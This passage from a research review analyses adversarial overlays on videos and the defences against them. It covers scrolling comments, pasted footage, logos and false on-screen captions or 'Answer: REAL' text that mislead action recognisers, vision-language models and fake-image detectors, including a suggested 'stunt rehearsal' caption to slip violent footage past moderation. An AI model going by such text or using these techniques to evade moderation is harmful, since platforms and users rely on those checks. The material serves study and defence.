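Chen and colleagues show two examples for C3D in which adding comments shifts the hottest points on the heat map. Jiang and colleagues report that in targeted attacks the heat moves onto the inserted footage, even when the patches do not appear in consecutive frames. In *OccludeNet*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) pasted backpacks, handbags, suitcases and dogs over people in Kinetics-400 videos, and the heat often fell on these ordinary objects too.

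A shift in the heat map is only weak evidence that the overlay draws the model's response. Each heat map is drawn for one label, usually the predicted one, so a change from "surfing" to "billiards" will change the map whatever the cause. When the overlay is real footage of billiards, a model that recognises billiards should respond to that area. Covering part of the surfer could also move the hottest point, even if the overlay itself draws no response.

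Neither attack paper shows heat maps for overlays that failed to change the label. If the heat shifts just as much for those overlays, the shift does not explain the wrong label. A better test would be to draw the heat map for the original label on every video and compare successful overlays with unsuccessful ones.

### Weak cues and the small role of motion

Action models depend less on movement than people might expect. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four convolutional models had all labelled correctly and replaced all the frames in each video with copies of a single frame. The models still labelled 62 to 69% of these motionless videos correctly.

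Accuracy was higher with all of a clip's frames in random order than with one frame repeated. Shuffling rows of pixels within the frames lowered accuracy much more than shuffling the frames themselves. A video of someone riding a horse was still classified correctly after every shuffle, probably because the horse and the farm were enough to identify the action. Shuffling easily caused errors on a video of someone eating chips in front of a wooden wall, where neither the hand nor the wall revealed much about the action.

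These figures may understate how much motion matters. About half of the original 4,000 videos were excluded because at least one model had mislabelled them, and the rest may have had unusually clear scenery or objects. Kinetics also has many actions that are recognisable from a still image.

Newer models can be more sensitive to the order of frames. Alrasheed and colleagues played videos backwards from Something-Something V2, a dataset with labels such as "pushing something from left to right". When reversal changed a prediction, V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to an opposite action.

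A model that relies on scenery could be easy to fool with comments. If it recognises surfing mainly from the waves, letters across the waves interfere with its main evidence but hardly affect a viewer watching the surfer. However, rich scenery can also protect a model. Zhou and colleagues found that covering the person with an object had relatively little effect on recognition of swimming, surfing and rock climbing, because the surroundings still indicated the right label. It did much more harm to recognition of eating a burger, brushing teeth and playing the flute.

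The attack papers do not break down their fooling rates by action, so it is unclear which effect is stronger for comments. They also don't show whether the attack works better on videos that the model can recognise from a single frame. There is good evidence that action recognition models rely on scenery, but the idea that this helps explain the comment attack is still a guess.

Hwang and colleagues' tests with norm-bounded noise suggest that an attack does not need movement. Noise that varied over time reduced I3D's accuracy on the test videos from 100% to 0.3%. Noise that was identical in every frame was less effective, but still reduced accuracy to 17.9%.

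### How rare are the overlays that work?

For each model, Chen and colleagues allowed as many random tries as the number of queries reinforcement learning had used, an average of 4,273 for C3D on UCF-101. The 68.8% random baseline in their table is therefore the share of videos for which at least one of thousands of random arrangements worked, not the error rate for ordinary comments.

Suppose that each random overlay has a 1 in 4,000 chance of fooling the model. The chance that at least one of 4,273 tries works is

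1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^4,273 ≈ 66%.

An overlay that almost never works can produce a fooling rate close to the one in the table. The same rate could also arise if almost any comment causes a wrong label in two thirds of the videos and no comment does in the remaining third.

The table sets only loose limits on the average chance that one random overlay succeeds. If every video had the same chance and received 4,273 tries, that chance would be about 1 in 3,700. If the videos differ, the average must be higher, because repeated successes on an easily fooled video raise the average but not the fooling rate. The average cannot exceed the fooling rate of 68.8%, because additional tries can only increase the share of videos fooled.

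This range is far too wide to show whether the attack exploits a rare worst case or a general fragility. On a platform with a million videos that the model would otherwise label correctly, comments would cause about 270 mistakes at a rate of 1 in 3,700, and 100,000 at a rate of 10%. Chen and colleagues could have measured the rate with very little extra work by reporting how often the first random overlay on each video changed the label.

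The gap in success rate between reinforcement learning and random placement hints at how rare effective arrangements are. On C3D with UCF-101, the gap is 21 percentage points, so they are rare enough for learning to help. On I3D-Slow with HMDB-51, the success rates are 98.0% and 99.0%, a difference of one video, after an average of only 949 tries. By the same calculation, at least 1 in about 240 random overlays must work on that model. Its accuracy was only 34.9% even without an attack, so the correct label may often have scored only slightly higher than the next one.

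A more sophisticated search does not always help. Basin hopping did worse than random placement in three of the six tests and no better in a fourth. Against C3D on UCF-101, it used 10,473 queries, more than twice as many as random placement, but fooled the model on slightly fewer videos.

The closest substitute for the missing error rate comes from tests with ordinary objects. When Grover and colleagues added a still object covering up to 20% of the frame, I3D lost at least 4.4% of its correct labels and VideoMAE lost at least 1.4%. With moving objects, the losses were at least 36% and 8.5%. The objects were often larger than the comments and had fewer edges, so the rates for comments could be higher or lower.

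Zhou and colleagues got similar results on Kinetics-400, although their objects moved with the person and sometimes covered the person for only part of the clip. The percentages in the header are object sizes relative to the box around the person.

| Model | No object | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 71.3% | 68.5% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
| UniFormerV2 | 82.6% | 80.8% | 77.7% | 71.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 82.2% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 74.7% |
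| InternVideo2 | 84.3% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

The transformers lose less accuracy than I3D and keep most of their correct labels even when a fairly large object is placed over the person. A transformer's training also seems to matter. When Alrasheed and colleagues tested more severe occlusion, VideoMAE and TimeSformer, which were fully trained on the task, lost far more accuracy than V-JEPA 2, whose main network stayed frozen while a small classifier learnt the labels. The models also differed in size and number of frames, so training may not be the only reason.

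For older convolutional networks, the comment attack probably exploits a weakness that ordinary moving objects also expose. Transformers are less easily misled by random obstructions, but they can still fail often when an attacker searches for ones that work. In Plinskiy and colleagues' tests, which mostly used norm-bounded perturbations, targeted attacks succeeded on 69% of videos for UniFormerV2 and 55% for TSM, an older and less accurate convolutional network.

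## When the model can read the inserted text

The bullet-screen attack probably does not depend on the meaning of its captions, but a video-language model can read inserted text. An attacker who wants such a model to label a surfing video "billiards" can write "a man is playing billiards" across the picture and upload the file, without optimising noise, searching for a good position or querying the model.

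In a video-language model, a vision network usually turns sampled frames into tokens, and a language model uses those tokens and the user's question to write an answer. People want these models to read signs, subtitles and scoreboards, so the tokens carry what the letters spell as well as what they look like. If a caption contradicts the scene, the language model may base its answer on the caption, and an attack that relies on this is called a typographic attack.

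A model that can read inserted text can be affected by what the text says as well as by how it looks. One test of whether the meaning matters is to replace a false claim with random words of the same size, which should do much less harm if it does. A true caption should then also make the model more accurate.

### From CLIP to video

Researchers first described typographic attacks on CLIP, a model for still images that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and a matching text produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label with the highest similarity:

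s(c) = (u · v_c) / (‖u‖ ‖v_c‖),

where u is the list for the picture and v_c is the list for label c.

A word inside the picture can move u towards the text for that word. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat". Someone props a note with the word "cat" on it against the dog, and the "cat" score rises to 0.29. CLIP now outputs "cat", although the dog is in full view. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that Goh and colleagues found this behaviour in 2021 using handwritten labels on objects.

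The weakness is widespread. Iranmanesh and Liu cite a test of 99 models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points on photographs with handwritten labels. They also simulated a household robot that used CLIP to recognise objects, and placed stickers with object names around the rooms. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 runs, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object.

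Liu (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, reports that large vision-language models often build on CLIP's image representations, and that tests have found they share CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, attributes the success of these attacks to the models' tendency to treat text in an image as evidence.

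Text can outweigh the visual evidence even when it doesn't appear in the video. *Words Speak Louder* (2026) tested three vision-language models on clips in which a speaker's words suggest the wrong sentiment. The models judged 61 to 69% of the clips correctly from muted video alone, but only 13 to 22% when they also received a transcript.

### False captions in VisualTextTrap

The most detailed test of captions on video is VisualTextTrap, a benchmark of 6,057 samples from *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Its videos and multiple-choice questions come from the existing collections LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. Each question is about actions, time, objects or space and has four possible answers.

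Each sample has a caption that contradicts the video, one that agrees with it, or no added caption. To make a contradictory caption, the team gave a language model the question, the right answer and a wrong one, and asked for a short false description. They put the caption on every frame, varied its colour and position, and kept it away from the parts of the picture needed to answer the question. People checked the results.

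One of the action questions asks what a person in a grey jacket does after tying a horse to a green pole. The options are feeding the horse, leading another horse, opening a black case and cleaning the stable. The correct answer is opening the case. The caption states that the person cleans the stable after tying up the horse, which repeats much of the question's wording and names a wrong option that is plausible in the setting.

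Each false caption has a conflict score from 1 to 5:

1. It mentions something marginal and does not directly deny the right answer.
2. It attributes an action or state to the wrong person or thing.
3. It gets a property wrong, such as a colour or posture.
4. It cannot be true together with the right answer. The stable caption is at this level.
5. It states the exact opposite, such as "left" for "right".

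The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, with 235 billion and 8 billion parameters. The last two columns are estimates from summary indices in the paper.

| Part of the benchmark | Model | Correct, false caption | Gave the caption's answer | Correct, no caption | Correct, true caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 7.4% | 74% | 73% |
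| LLaVA-Video | Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 60.1% | unclear | unclear |
| LLaVA-Video | Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 71.1% | 87% | 99% |
| TemporalBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9% | 38.0% | 74–77% | 83–87% |
| TemporalBench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.7% | 73.2% | unclear | unclear |
| TemporalBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.1% | 87.9% | 62% | 94% |

The 50.2% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-235B is probably too high, because a model cannot answer 50.2% of the questions correctly and give the caption's wrong answer to another 60.1%. Other figures in the same row imply an accuracy of about 33%.

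Qwen3-VL-8B mostly followed the caption whether it was true or false. With false captions, its accuracy on TemporalBench was far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Accuracy would not normally drop that low if the captions only hid visual evidence. Qi and colleagues also found that, in most cases, a false caption lowered the model's probability for the right answer and raised it for the answer in the caption, which is consistent with the model following the text.

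Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about one percentage point when given false captions on LLaVA-Video, and true captions did not help, so the captions seem to have had little influence on its answers. On TemporalBench, however, it lost about 15 points. Qi and colleagues call the problem pervasive, which is true of the open models but too strong for Gemini.

Surprisingly, the 8B model scored 87% without captions, well above Gemini's 74%. LLaVA-Video is a collection of training data, so perhaps the Qwen models had already learnt from similar questions. A high score also doesn't always show that a model uses the video. *Video-Index* (2026) audited 115 video benchmarks and found that 35 failed its checks before a model received any visual input.

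The appendix gives overall scores for each type of question. On action questions from LLaVA-Video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0%, Qwen3-VL-235B 49.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B 26.7%. On those from TemporalBench, the same models scored 69.0%, 40.8% and 23.6%. The paper does not limit these scores to videos with false captions, so they can't show how much the captions hurt performance on action questions.

Qi and colleagues conclude that false captions about actions are the easiest to resist, because an action usually takes little time and changes only part of the picture. Gemini's scores on LLaVA-Video fit this, with action highest at 77.0% and time lowest at 67.2%. But both Qwen models scored much higher on objects than on actions there (63.4% against 49.5% for the larger model, and 46.1% against 26.7% for the smaller).

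The effect of a stronger conflict between the caption and the video depends on the model. As the conflict grew from weak to strong, the share of Gemini's errors that matched the caption fell by about a third on LLaVA-Video and a tenth on TemporalBench. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose by 16% and 2%. Gemini may be better at detecting a direct contradiction, in which case a caption that is only slightly wrong would be more effective against it.

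### Naming an answer or naming an object

The stable caption closely matches the wording of one of the options. Such a match may matter, as suggested by the very different results that Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) got on two benchmarks in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. WorldSense has multiple-choice questions that often require both picture and sound. MMA-Bench has questions about what is visible or audible in a clip, and the answer is one of 49 labels, such as "cat". For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer at random, put it on screen and counted how often the model gave it.

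A model sometimes gives the chosen wrong answer without any attack, so the table also shows this rate for the unaltered videos.

| Model | WorldSense, unaltered | WorldSense, false text | MMA-Bench visual questions, unaltered | MMA-Bench visual questions, false text | MMA-Bench audio questions, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 49.8% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
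| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 56.7% | 0.15% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

On-screen text steered Gemini 3.7 Flash to the attacker's false answer on 56.7% of WorldSense questions but only 2.6% of MMA-Bench's visual questions. Chance explains little of this gap. A wrong answer will often match the attacker's choice by accident on WorldSense, which has three wrong options per question, but rarely on MMA-Bench, which has 48 labels. Subtracting these accidental matches still leaves an effect of 47 points on WorldSense and about 2.5 on MMA-Bench.

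The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. Without an attack, Gemini 3.7 Flash answers 69.3% of the WorldSense questions correctly and 97.3% of the visual questions in MMA-Bench. A model may rely more on a caption when its confidence in the answer is low. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that their captions also raised the probability of the false answer on questions the model had already got wrong.

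Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though. The model was wrong on 30.7% of the WorldSense questions before the attack. Even if it gave the attacker's answer to all of these after the attack, it must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least another 26% of the questions, which is a fooling rate of at least 37%. The same calculation gives a rate of at least 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

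On-screen text may also mislead a model more when the picture provides less evidence against it. MMA-Bench's audio questions use the same labels as its visual ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is nearly as accurate on them (95.0%). Yet on-screen text misled it on 12.2% of the audio questions, almost five times the visual rate. A clear view of a cat is strong evidence that the word "horse" is wrong about what is visible, but weaker evidence about what is making the noise.

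An answer option may also work better because the model can simply repeat it as its answer. In a related test with injected speech, reciting a wrong option in full instead of giving only its letter raised the success rate from 23% to 64% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but only from 33% to 36% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. No experiment separates this explanation from the others. To help do so, researchers could ask the WorldSense questions without listing the options, or the MMA-Bench questions with only four options.

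For action recognition, these results suggest that the question matters as much as the overlay. Naming an obvious action such as surfing is more like identifying a cat, so a false caption would probably seldom mislead a strong model. It would be more likely to mislead the model about what someone did next, or how they did it. This is an inference, because neither study had a model choose from a list of actions like the one in Kinetics.

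The white-comment attack rarely forced a chosen label on UCF-101, even with tens of thousands of queries per video. With no queries, plain false text steered Qwen2.5-Omni to a chosen label on 50% of MMA-Bench's visual questions, but the rate for the Gemini models was never above 6%. MMA-Bench, with 49 labels, is a closer match to UCF-101's 101 actions than WorldSense, with four options, but the tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

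### Where the model's attention goes

Chen and Ghadiyaram compared attacks that worked with attacks that failed, a comparison missing from the heat maps for the comment attack. They asked a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni questions about what was visible in each clip, with false text shown during a quarter or half of it. They measured how much of the model's attention to the video went to that part.

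When the text lasted for a quarter of the clip, that stretch received 26.7% of the attention for correct answers and 34.5% for incorrect ones. When it lasted for half, the figures were 44.3% and 52.5%. The stretch's share of attention was therefore roughly proportional to its length, or a little less, for correct answers, and higher for incorrect ones.

The team then added a sentence to the question telling the model to ignore misleading text, without changing the videos. In 20 cases, a wrong answer became right, and the attention share fell by an average of 10.9 points. In three cases, a right answer became wrong, and the share rose by 2.5 points. This fits the idea that the text causes the error by attracting the model's attention, but doesn't prove it. The measured stretch contains part of the scene as well as the text, and a model could also attend to the text because it had already reached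 the wrong answer.

### Random words as a control

If false captions work because of what they say, random words should mislead models less. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, September 2026) tested this on vision-language models that judge whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated. The study used still images, but it included a random-word control, which the video studies lack.

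The team placed one of five overlays at the top of each picture:

- two random words, such as "piano basket"
- a label, such as "REAL"
- an instruction, such as "Answer: REAL"
- a file path with the word "real" or "fake" in it
- a logo, from the photo agency Getty Images to suggest a photograph or from Google's Gemini to suggest AI

The random words matched the instruction in number of characters, size and style. The table gives fooling rates for two commercial models on 1,250 real and 1,250 AI-generated images.

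| Overlay | GPT-5.4, real judged fake | GPT-5.4, fake judged real | Claude Sonnet 5, real judged fake | Claude Sonnet 5, fake judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Label | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | 32.5% | 57.8% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| File path | 79.5% | 17.4% | 97.4% | 13.8% |
| Logo | 41.4% | 46.0% | 30.8% | 31.8% |

The instruction was about 4 to 15 times as effective as random words of the same length, so most of its effect must come from its meaning. But on Ivy-xDetector, a model specialised in this task, random words still made 21.5% of the correctly detected fakes pass as real. This may be the older kind of weakness, in which text misleads a model by its shape rather than its meaning.

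Inserting the correct label helped models fix their mistakes. Lee and colleagues took 100 images that Ivy-xDetector had misjudged and added an instruction that gave the right answer. The model then judged 74 of them correctly, compared with 38 when the added text was random words. Veritas++, another specialised model, corrected 61 errors with the correct label and 15 with random words.

Misleading text in a file path doesn't always change a model's answer. A path containing "fake" turned almost all of Claude Sonnet 5's correct judgements of real photographs into errors, while a path containing "real" misled it on only 13.8% of the fakes. In an example response, a model accepts a path that points to AI generation but dismisses one that claims authenticity. A person might reason the same way, since a forger has an obvious motive to write "real" and few people would label their own photograph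 "fake".

Both commercial models labelled most pictures real even without an overlay. GPT-5.4 detected 48.7% of the fakes and Claude Sonnet 5 detected 41.8%. The fooling rates for fakes therefore cover only the minority that these models had detected.

Lee and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when models reasoned before answering than when they answered directly, in 42 of 48 comparisons. With a false label on real photographs, for instance, the fooling rate for Qwen3.8 rose from 42.4% to 87.1%. Sample responses suggest that the models can use the false text as one reason for their verdict. On LLaVA-Video, Qi and colleagues found that prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its accuracy under false captions only slightly, from 27.8% to 29.5%.

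Larger models were not safer either. A false label fooled the smallest of three Qwen3.5 models on 57% of real photographs and the largest on 89%, although the largest was more accurate overall without an attack. The test used only 100 real photographs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Perhaps a larger model reads the text more reliably and connects it more readily with the question.

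Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a strong model can resist many false captions, so these trends won't necessarily continue. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are no longer the leading models, and there seem to be no published tests of this kind on GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Evidence or instruction?

Inserted text can make a claim about the scene, such as "cleans the stable", or tell the model what to answer, such as "Answer: REAL". The detector results suggest that models don't simply follow whatever they read, because the instruction did not consistently work better than the bare label. With GPT-5.4, it did better on fakes (57.8% against 45.2%) but no better on real photographs. With Claude Sonnet 5, it did much worse on real photographs (35.4% against 61.0%).

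Zhang and Baroian (2026) tested ten models in *Render Before Reading* and found that the models were less likely to follow a hostile instruction when it came as an image than when it came as ordinary text. They suspect that training teaches models to obey typed instructions but to treat pictures as material to describe.

False claims lose less of their effect than instructions do when they appear on screen instead of in the prompt. When Chen and Ghadiyaram typed the false answer into the WorldSense prompt instead of showing it in the video, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave that answer 53.8% of the time, slightly less than the 56.7% for on-screen text. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the false answer more often when it was typed (46.6%) than when it was on screen (41.0%). Training a model to ignore instructions in images would therefore probably leave much of the problem, because a false caption need not contain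 an instruction.

### What the attacker still has to know

An attacker can use a false caption without access to the model, but has to know or guess the question. In VisualTextTrap and WorldSense, the text comes from one of the listed answers. Someone who uploads a video does not normally see the prompt given to the platform's moderation model, let alone a list of options.

Attackers may not need to see the model's prompt, because the likely questions are easy to guess. A moderation model will probably have to decide whether a video shows violence, so someone uploading a street fight could add "stunt rehearsal" to the picture. None of these studies tested such a caption on real moderation prompts, but *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of text in the view of cameras on wearable devices, suggests that moderation could favour the attacker. Across 12 models, inserted text was especially effective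 when the model had to make an explicit judgement or give advice, and it worked better when it fitted the scene.

Cao, Song and colleagues found that video-language models overlooked harmful insets that were clearly visible, so visibility alone is not enough for an overlay to influence the answer. A caption may have more influence because it bears directly on the question and is already in words.

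People can read the caption too. A viewer who sees "cleans the stable" while someone opens a case will probably notice the mismatch, whereas an irrelevant comment gives no such clue. None of these studies asked viewers whether the false text looked suspicious. Many people might not find a wrong caption unusual on a platform full of jokes, mistranslations and misleading titles.

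## Defences that smooth, mask or filter the inserted region

A defender can try to repair a video before the model labels it by smoothing, filling in or masking whatever an attacker has added. Most of these defences were developed for photographs with patches of optimised noise. They rely on the inserted region having unusually sharp detail, sitting in one place or dominating the model's decision. Scrolling comments and pasted footage often don't meet one of these conditions.

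The results depend heavily on whether the attack was optimised with the defence in place. In a non-adaptive test, researchers finish the attack against the undefended model and only then switch the defence on. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended model and is usually stronger. Attackers who work through queries optimise against the defended model even if they don't know that a defence exists, because every answer comes from the defended system.

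### Smoothing sharp edges

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, designed a filter for patches of noise. It measures how abruptly the picture changes at each pixel and rescales the results so that the strongest edge scores 1 and the weakest 0. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and leaves a block alone unless its average score is above 0.1. In the remaining blocks, it changes each pixel to

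new value = x · (1 − λ · g),

where x is the original value, g is the edge score and λ sets the strength. The product λ · g cannot exceed 1.

Despite its name, the filter darkens edges rather than blurring them. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a value of 200 and an edge score of 0.3 drops to 62, and any pixel with a score above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested smoothing on photographs. Noise covering about 2% of the picture cut an image classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Smoothing restored it to 70.9%, while JPEG compression at quality 80 restored it only to 18.1%. Smoothing reduced accuracy on clean photographs modestly, to 71.1%. These attacks targeted the undefended classifier, but they also ran an attack designed to get past filters, and smoothing resisted it better than the other filters they tried.

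The filter relies on the attacker's region having sharper detail than the rest of the picture, and on the classifier not needing that detail. Apart from their outlines, rectangles of real footage have about as much detail as the video around them, so the filter has little to detect. White letters have sharp edges, but on a grey background, darkening a thin white stroke may produce a thin black one, which still disturbs the picture.

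### Comments and white squares under smoothing

Chen and colleagues applied the filter to every frame of their videos and compared the comments with a single white square. The last two columns show how much of each attack's original fooling rate remained after filtering.

| Dataset | Model | Comments, before and after | Square, before and after | Comments, share kept | Square, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
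| UCF-101 | C3D | 90.1% → 67.9% | 73.3% → 54.2% | 75% | 74% |
| UCF-101 | LRCN | 99.5% → 81.7% | 97.4% → 75.5% | 82% | 78% |
| UCF-101 | I3D-Slow | 96.5% → 84.7% | 92.1% → 65.0% | 88% | 71% |
| HMDB-51 | C3D | 91.2% → 70.7% | 92.2% → 59.8% | 78% | 65% |
| HMDB-51 | LRCN | 99.0% → 88.3% | 96.9% → 75.5% | 89% | 78% |
| HMDB-51 | I3D-Slow | 99.0% → 93.9% | 100.0% → 67.3% | 95% | 67% |

On C3D with UCF-101, smoothing cut the success rates of both the comments and the square by about a quarter. The comments had the higher rate under the defence only because they also had the higher rate without it. Chen and colleagues conclude from the defended rates that comments resist smoothing better than the square does, which is misleading in this case.

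The advantage is real in most of the other tests. On I3D-Slow with UCF-101, the gap between the two attacks grew from about four points to almost 20. With HMDB-51, the square started slightly ahead on both C3D and I3D-Slow but finished well behind.

This is surprising because the filter should damage the comments more than the white square. Letters are nearly all edge, whereas the inside of the square has few edges, so smoothing should leave most of it untouched. The switch from white strokes to black ones might explain why the comments held up, but not why the square did worse. Frames showing the videos after smoothing would help explain this, but the paper has none.

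Chen and colleagues do not say whether the attack was adaptive. If they smoothed finished attack videos, an attacker who queried the smoothed model would probably succeed more often than they report. They also give no accuracy for clean videos after smoothing, so the filter itself may have caused some of the errors counted as successful attacks.

The set of videos may also have changed, because in every row at least one of the defended percentages does not match a whole number of videos out of the 202 or 102 in the main experiment. Perhaps the team left out videos that the models mislabelled after smoothing alone. The team suggests text removal as a better defence but did not test it.

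### Finding and filling suspicious areas

Watermark removal, which Jamie Hayes proposed for photographs in 2018, uses a saliency map to find the area that most influences the classifier's output. The defence treats that area as the inserted patch and fills it in before the classifier labels the picture.

On a clean photograph, however, the strongest area is usually the object itself. When Naseer and colleagues tried the method on 50,000 photographs, accuracy on clean ones fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy was higher, at 67.7%, on photographs with a 2% noise patch, because the method had something harmful to remove.

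An overlay can therefore defeat this defence if it misleads the model without being the strongest area on the map. Scattered comments might do this, since no single comment has to dominate. Nobody seems to have tested watermark removal on such comments.

Jiang and colleagues tested smoothing and watermark removal against STDE, their attack that inserts rectangles of real footage. The fooling rate stayed between 98% and 100% on all three models. Because STDE keeps only patches that work, the occluded area is a more informative measure than the fooling rate.

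| Model | Goal | Area, no defence | Area, smoothing | Area, watermark removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | Any wrong label | 4.06% | 2.96% | 4.00% |
| Non-local | Any wrong label | 0.70% | 0.62% | 0.63% |
| TPN | Any wrong label | 3.64% | 2.64% | 3.33% |
| C3D | Chosen label | 18.7% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Non-local | Chosen label | 9.33% | 9.02% | 12.45% |
| TPN | Chosen label | 9.41% | 8.59% | 10.15% |

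Smoothing made untargeted attacks easier, reducing the patch area needed on C3D and TPN by about 27% compared with no defence. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the damage both defences do to the original video. If smoothing alone made C3D mislabel about a quarter of the videos, those videos would need almost no patch, which would account for the drop. Such damage rarely produces the specific wrong label that a targeted attack requires, and smoothing changed the area needed for targeted attacks much less.

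Watermark removal did make the attacker work harder in one case. On the Non-local network, forcing a chosen label took a third more area.

The areas and query counts differ between defences, so the team evidently ran the search against each defended model, although the paper does not call these attacks adaptive. This makes the result stronger evidence than a test on adversarial videos that had already been made.

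### Masking in two rounds

A defender who cannot find the patch can cover every place where it might be. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for photographs and works with any image classifier.

In the first round, the defence hides one part of the picture at a time, using each mask in a fixed set. The classifier labels each masked copy. If all the labels agree, the defence outputs that label.

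If the labels for the singly masked copies disagree, the defence takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If all of these doubly masked copies still get the minority label, the defence outputs it. Otherwise it discards that label and checks the next mask that produced a minority label. If no minority label survives, the defence outputs the majority label.

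The proof for this procedure assumes that the classifier labels a clean photograph, for example of a dog, correctly under every possible pair of masks, and that at least one mask completely covers the patch an attacker adds.

- Behind that mask, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so its label is "dog". If all the first-round labels agree, they must agree on "dog".
- A mask with the minority label "cat" fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back "dog".
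- If "dog" is itself a minority label, the mask that covers the patch passes the second round, because every second mask then falls on a picture with no patch left in it.

The output is "dog" in every case, whatever the patch contains, so the guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker with white-box access. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues guaranteed the correct label for 62.1% of test photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% accuracy on clean photographs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give several labels at once, and still ranks the original method as the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers.

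The masks have to be larger than the patch. *PatchCURE* (2023) restates the rule for one dimension:

m = p + s − 1,

where m is the width of the mask, p the width of the largest patch the defender expects, and s the distance between neighbouring mask positions. A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel picture is about 32 pixels wide. With steps of 33 pixels, the masks must be 64 pixels wide, and six positions in each direction are enough, or 36 masks in all. Two masks can then hide up to 16% of the picture. Smaller steps allow smaller masks, but the classifier has to label more copies.

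### Why four comments don't fit under one mask

Four comments cover about 7.5% of a frame, which sounds manageable. But one rectangular mask has to cover all four and everything between them.

Suppose several comments, each 9 pixels high, run across the full width of a frame of 112 by 112 pixels. If the highest starts 10 pixels from the top and the lowest starts at 90, the smallest rectangle around them all is 89 pixels high and covers 79% of the frame. Random placement also produces large rectangles. With four comments, the highest and lowest start about 62 pixels apart on average, which gives a rectangle covering 63% of the frame. Few models could recognise the action from the area outside it.

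The defender could use four narrow strips instead of one rectangle. Xiang and colleagues show that their method can handle more than one patch, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The table shows the mask rule applied to four full-width strips, assuming the defender knows the height of the text and the number of comments.

| Strip height | Positions for each strip | Sets of four strips | Picture hidden by one set |
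|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 104 | 4.6 million | Up to 32% |
| 12 pixels | 26 | 14,950 | Up to 43% |
| 21 pixels | 8 | 70 | Up to 75% |

The guarantee also requires the model to give the right label under every pair of sets. A pair can hide 64% of the picture with the lowest strips and all of it with the highest. If the defender keeps the number of masks workable, the masks hide too much of the picture for it to be recognisable.

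Moving patches cause a similar problem. STDE can put its rectangle in a different place in each frame, so a defender who tries 36 mask positions independently in each of 16 frames has about 10²⁵ combinations to test. A mask that stays still has to cover every place the rectangle appears.

This defence suits a logo that stays near one corner much better. The logos in the LogoStyleFool attack are at most 32 pixels wide in a 112-pixel frame. If masks 45 pixels wide were placed at six positions in each direction, at least one would always cover the logo, and any two would hide at most 32% of the picture. The guarantee would apply only to videos that the model still labels correctly under every pair of masks.

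### The tests with logos

Cao, Zhao and colleagues adapted smoothing and PatchCleanser to video and tested them against several attacks. They report one fooling rate for each attack, averaged over its targeted and untargeted versions. The undefended column below shows the same average, calculated from their separate targeted and untargeted results for C3D on UCF-101.

| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | PatchCleanser |
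|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-transparent watermark | 24% | 41% | 38% |
| Coloured rectangles | 38.5% | 39% | 29% |
| White comments | 49.5% | 41% | 42% |
| Logo, noise capped at each pixel | 73% | 40% | 42% |
| Logo, noise limited overall | 78% | 40% | 39% |

If the figures are taken at face value, the defences weaken the comment attack by only about eight points and the logo attack by more than 30. Cao, Zhao and colleagues say their logo attack performs on a par with its competitors under defence. The final rates are comparable, but the logo attack started far ahead and lost most of its lead.

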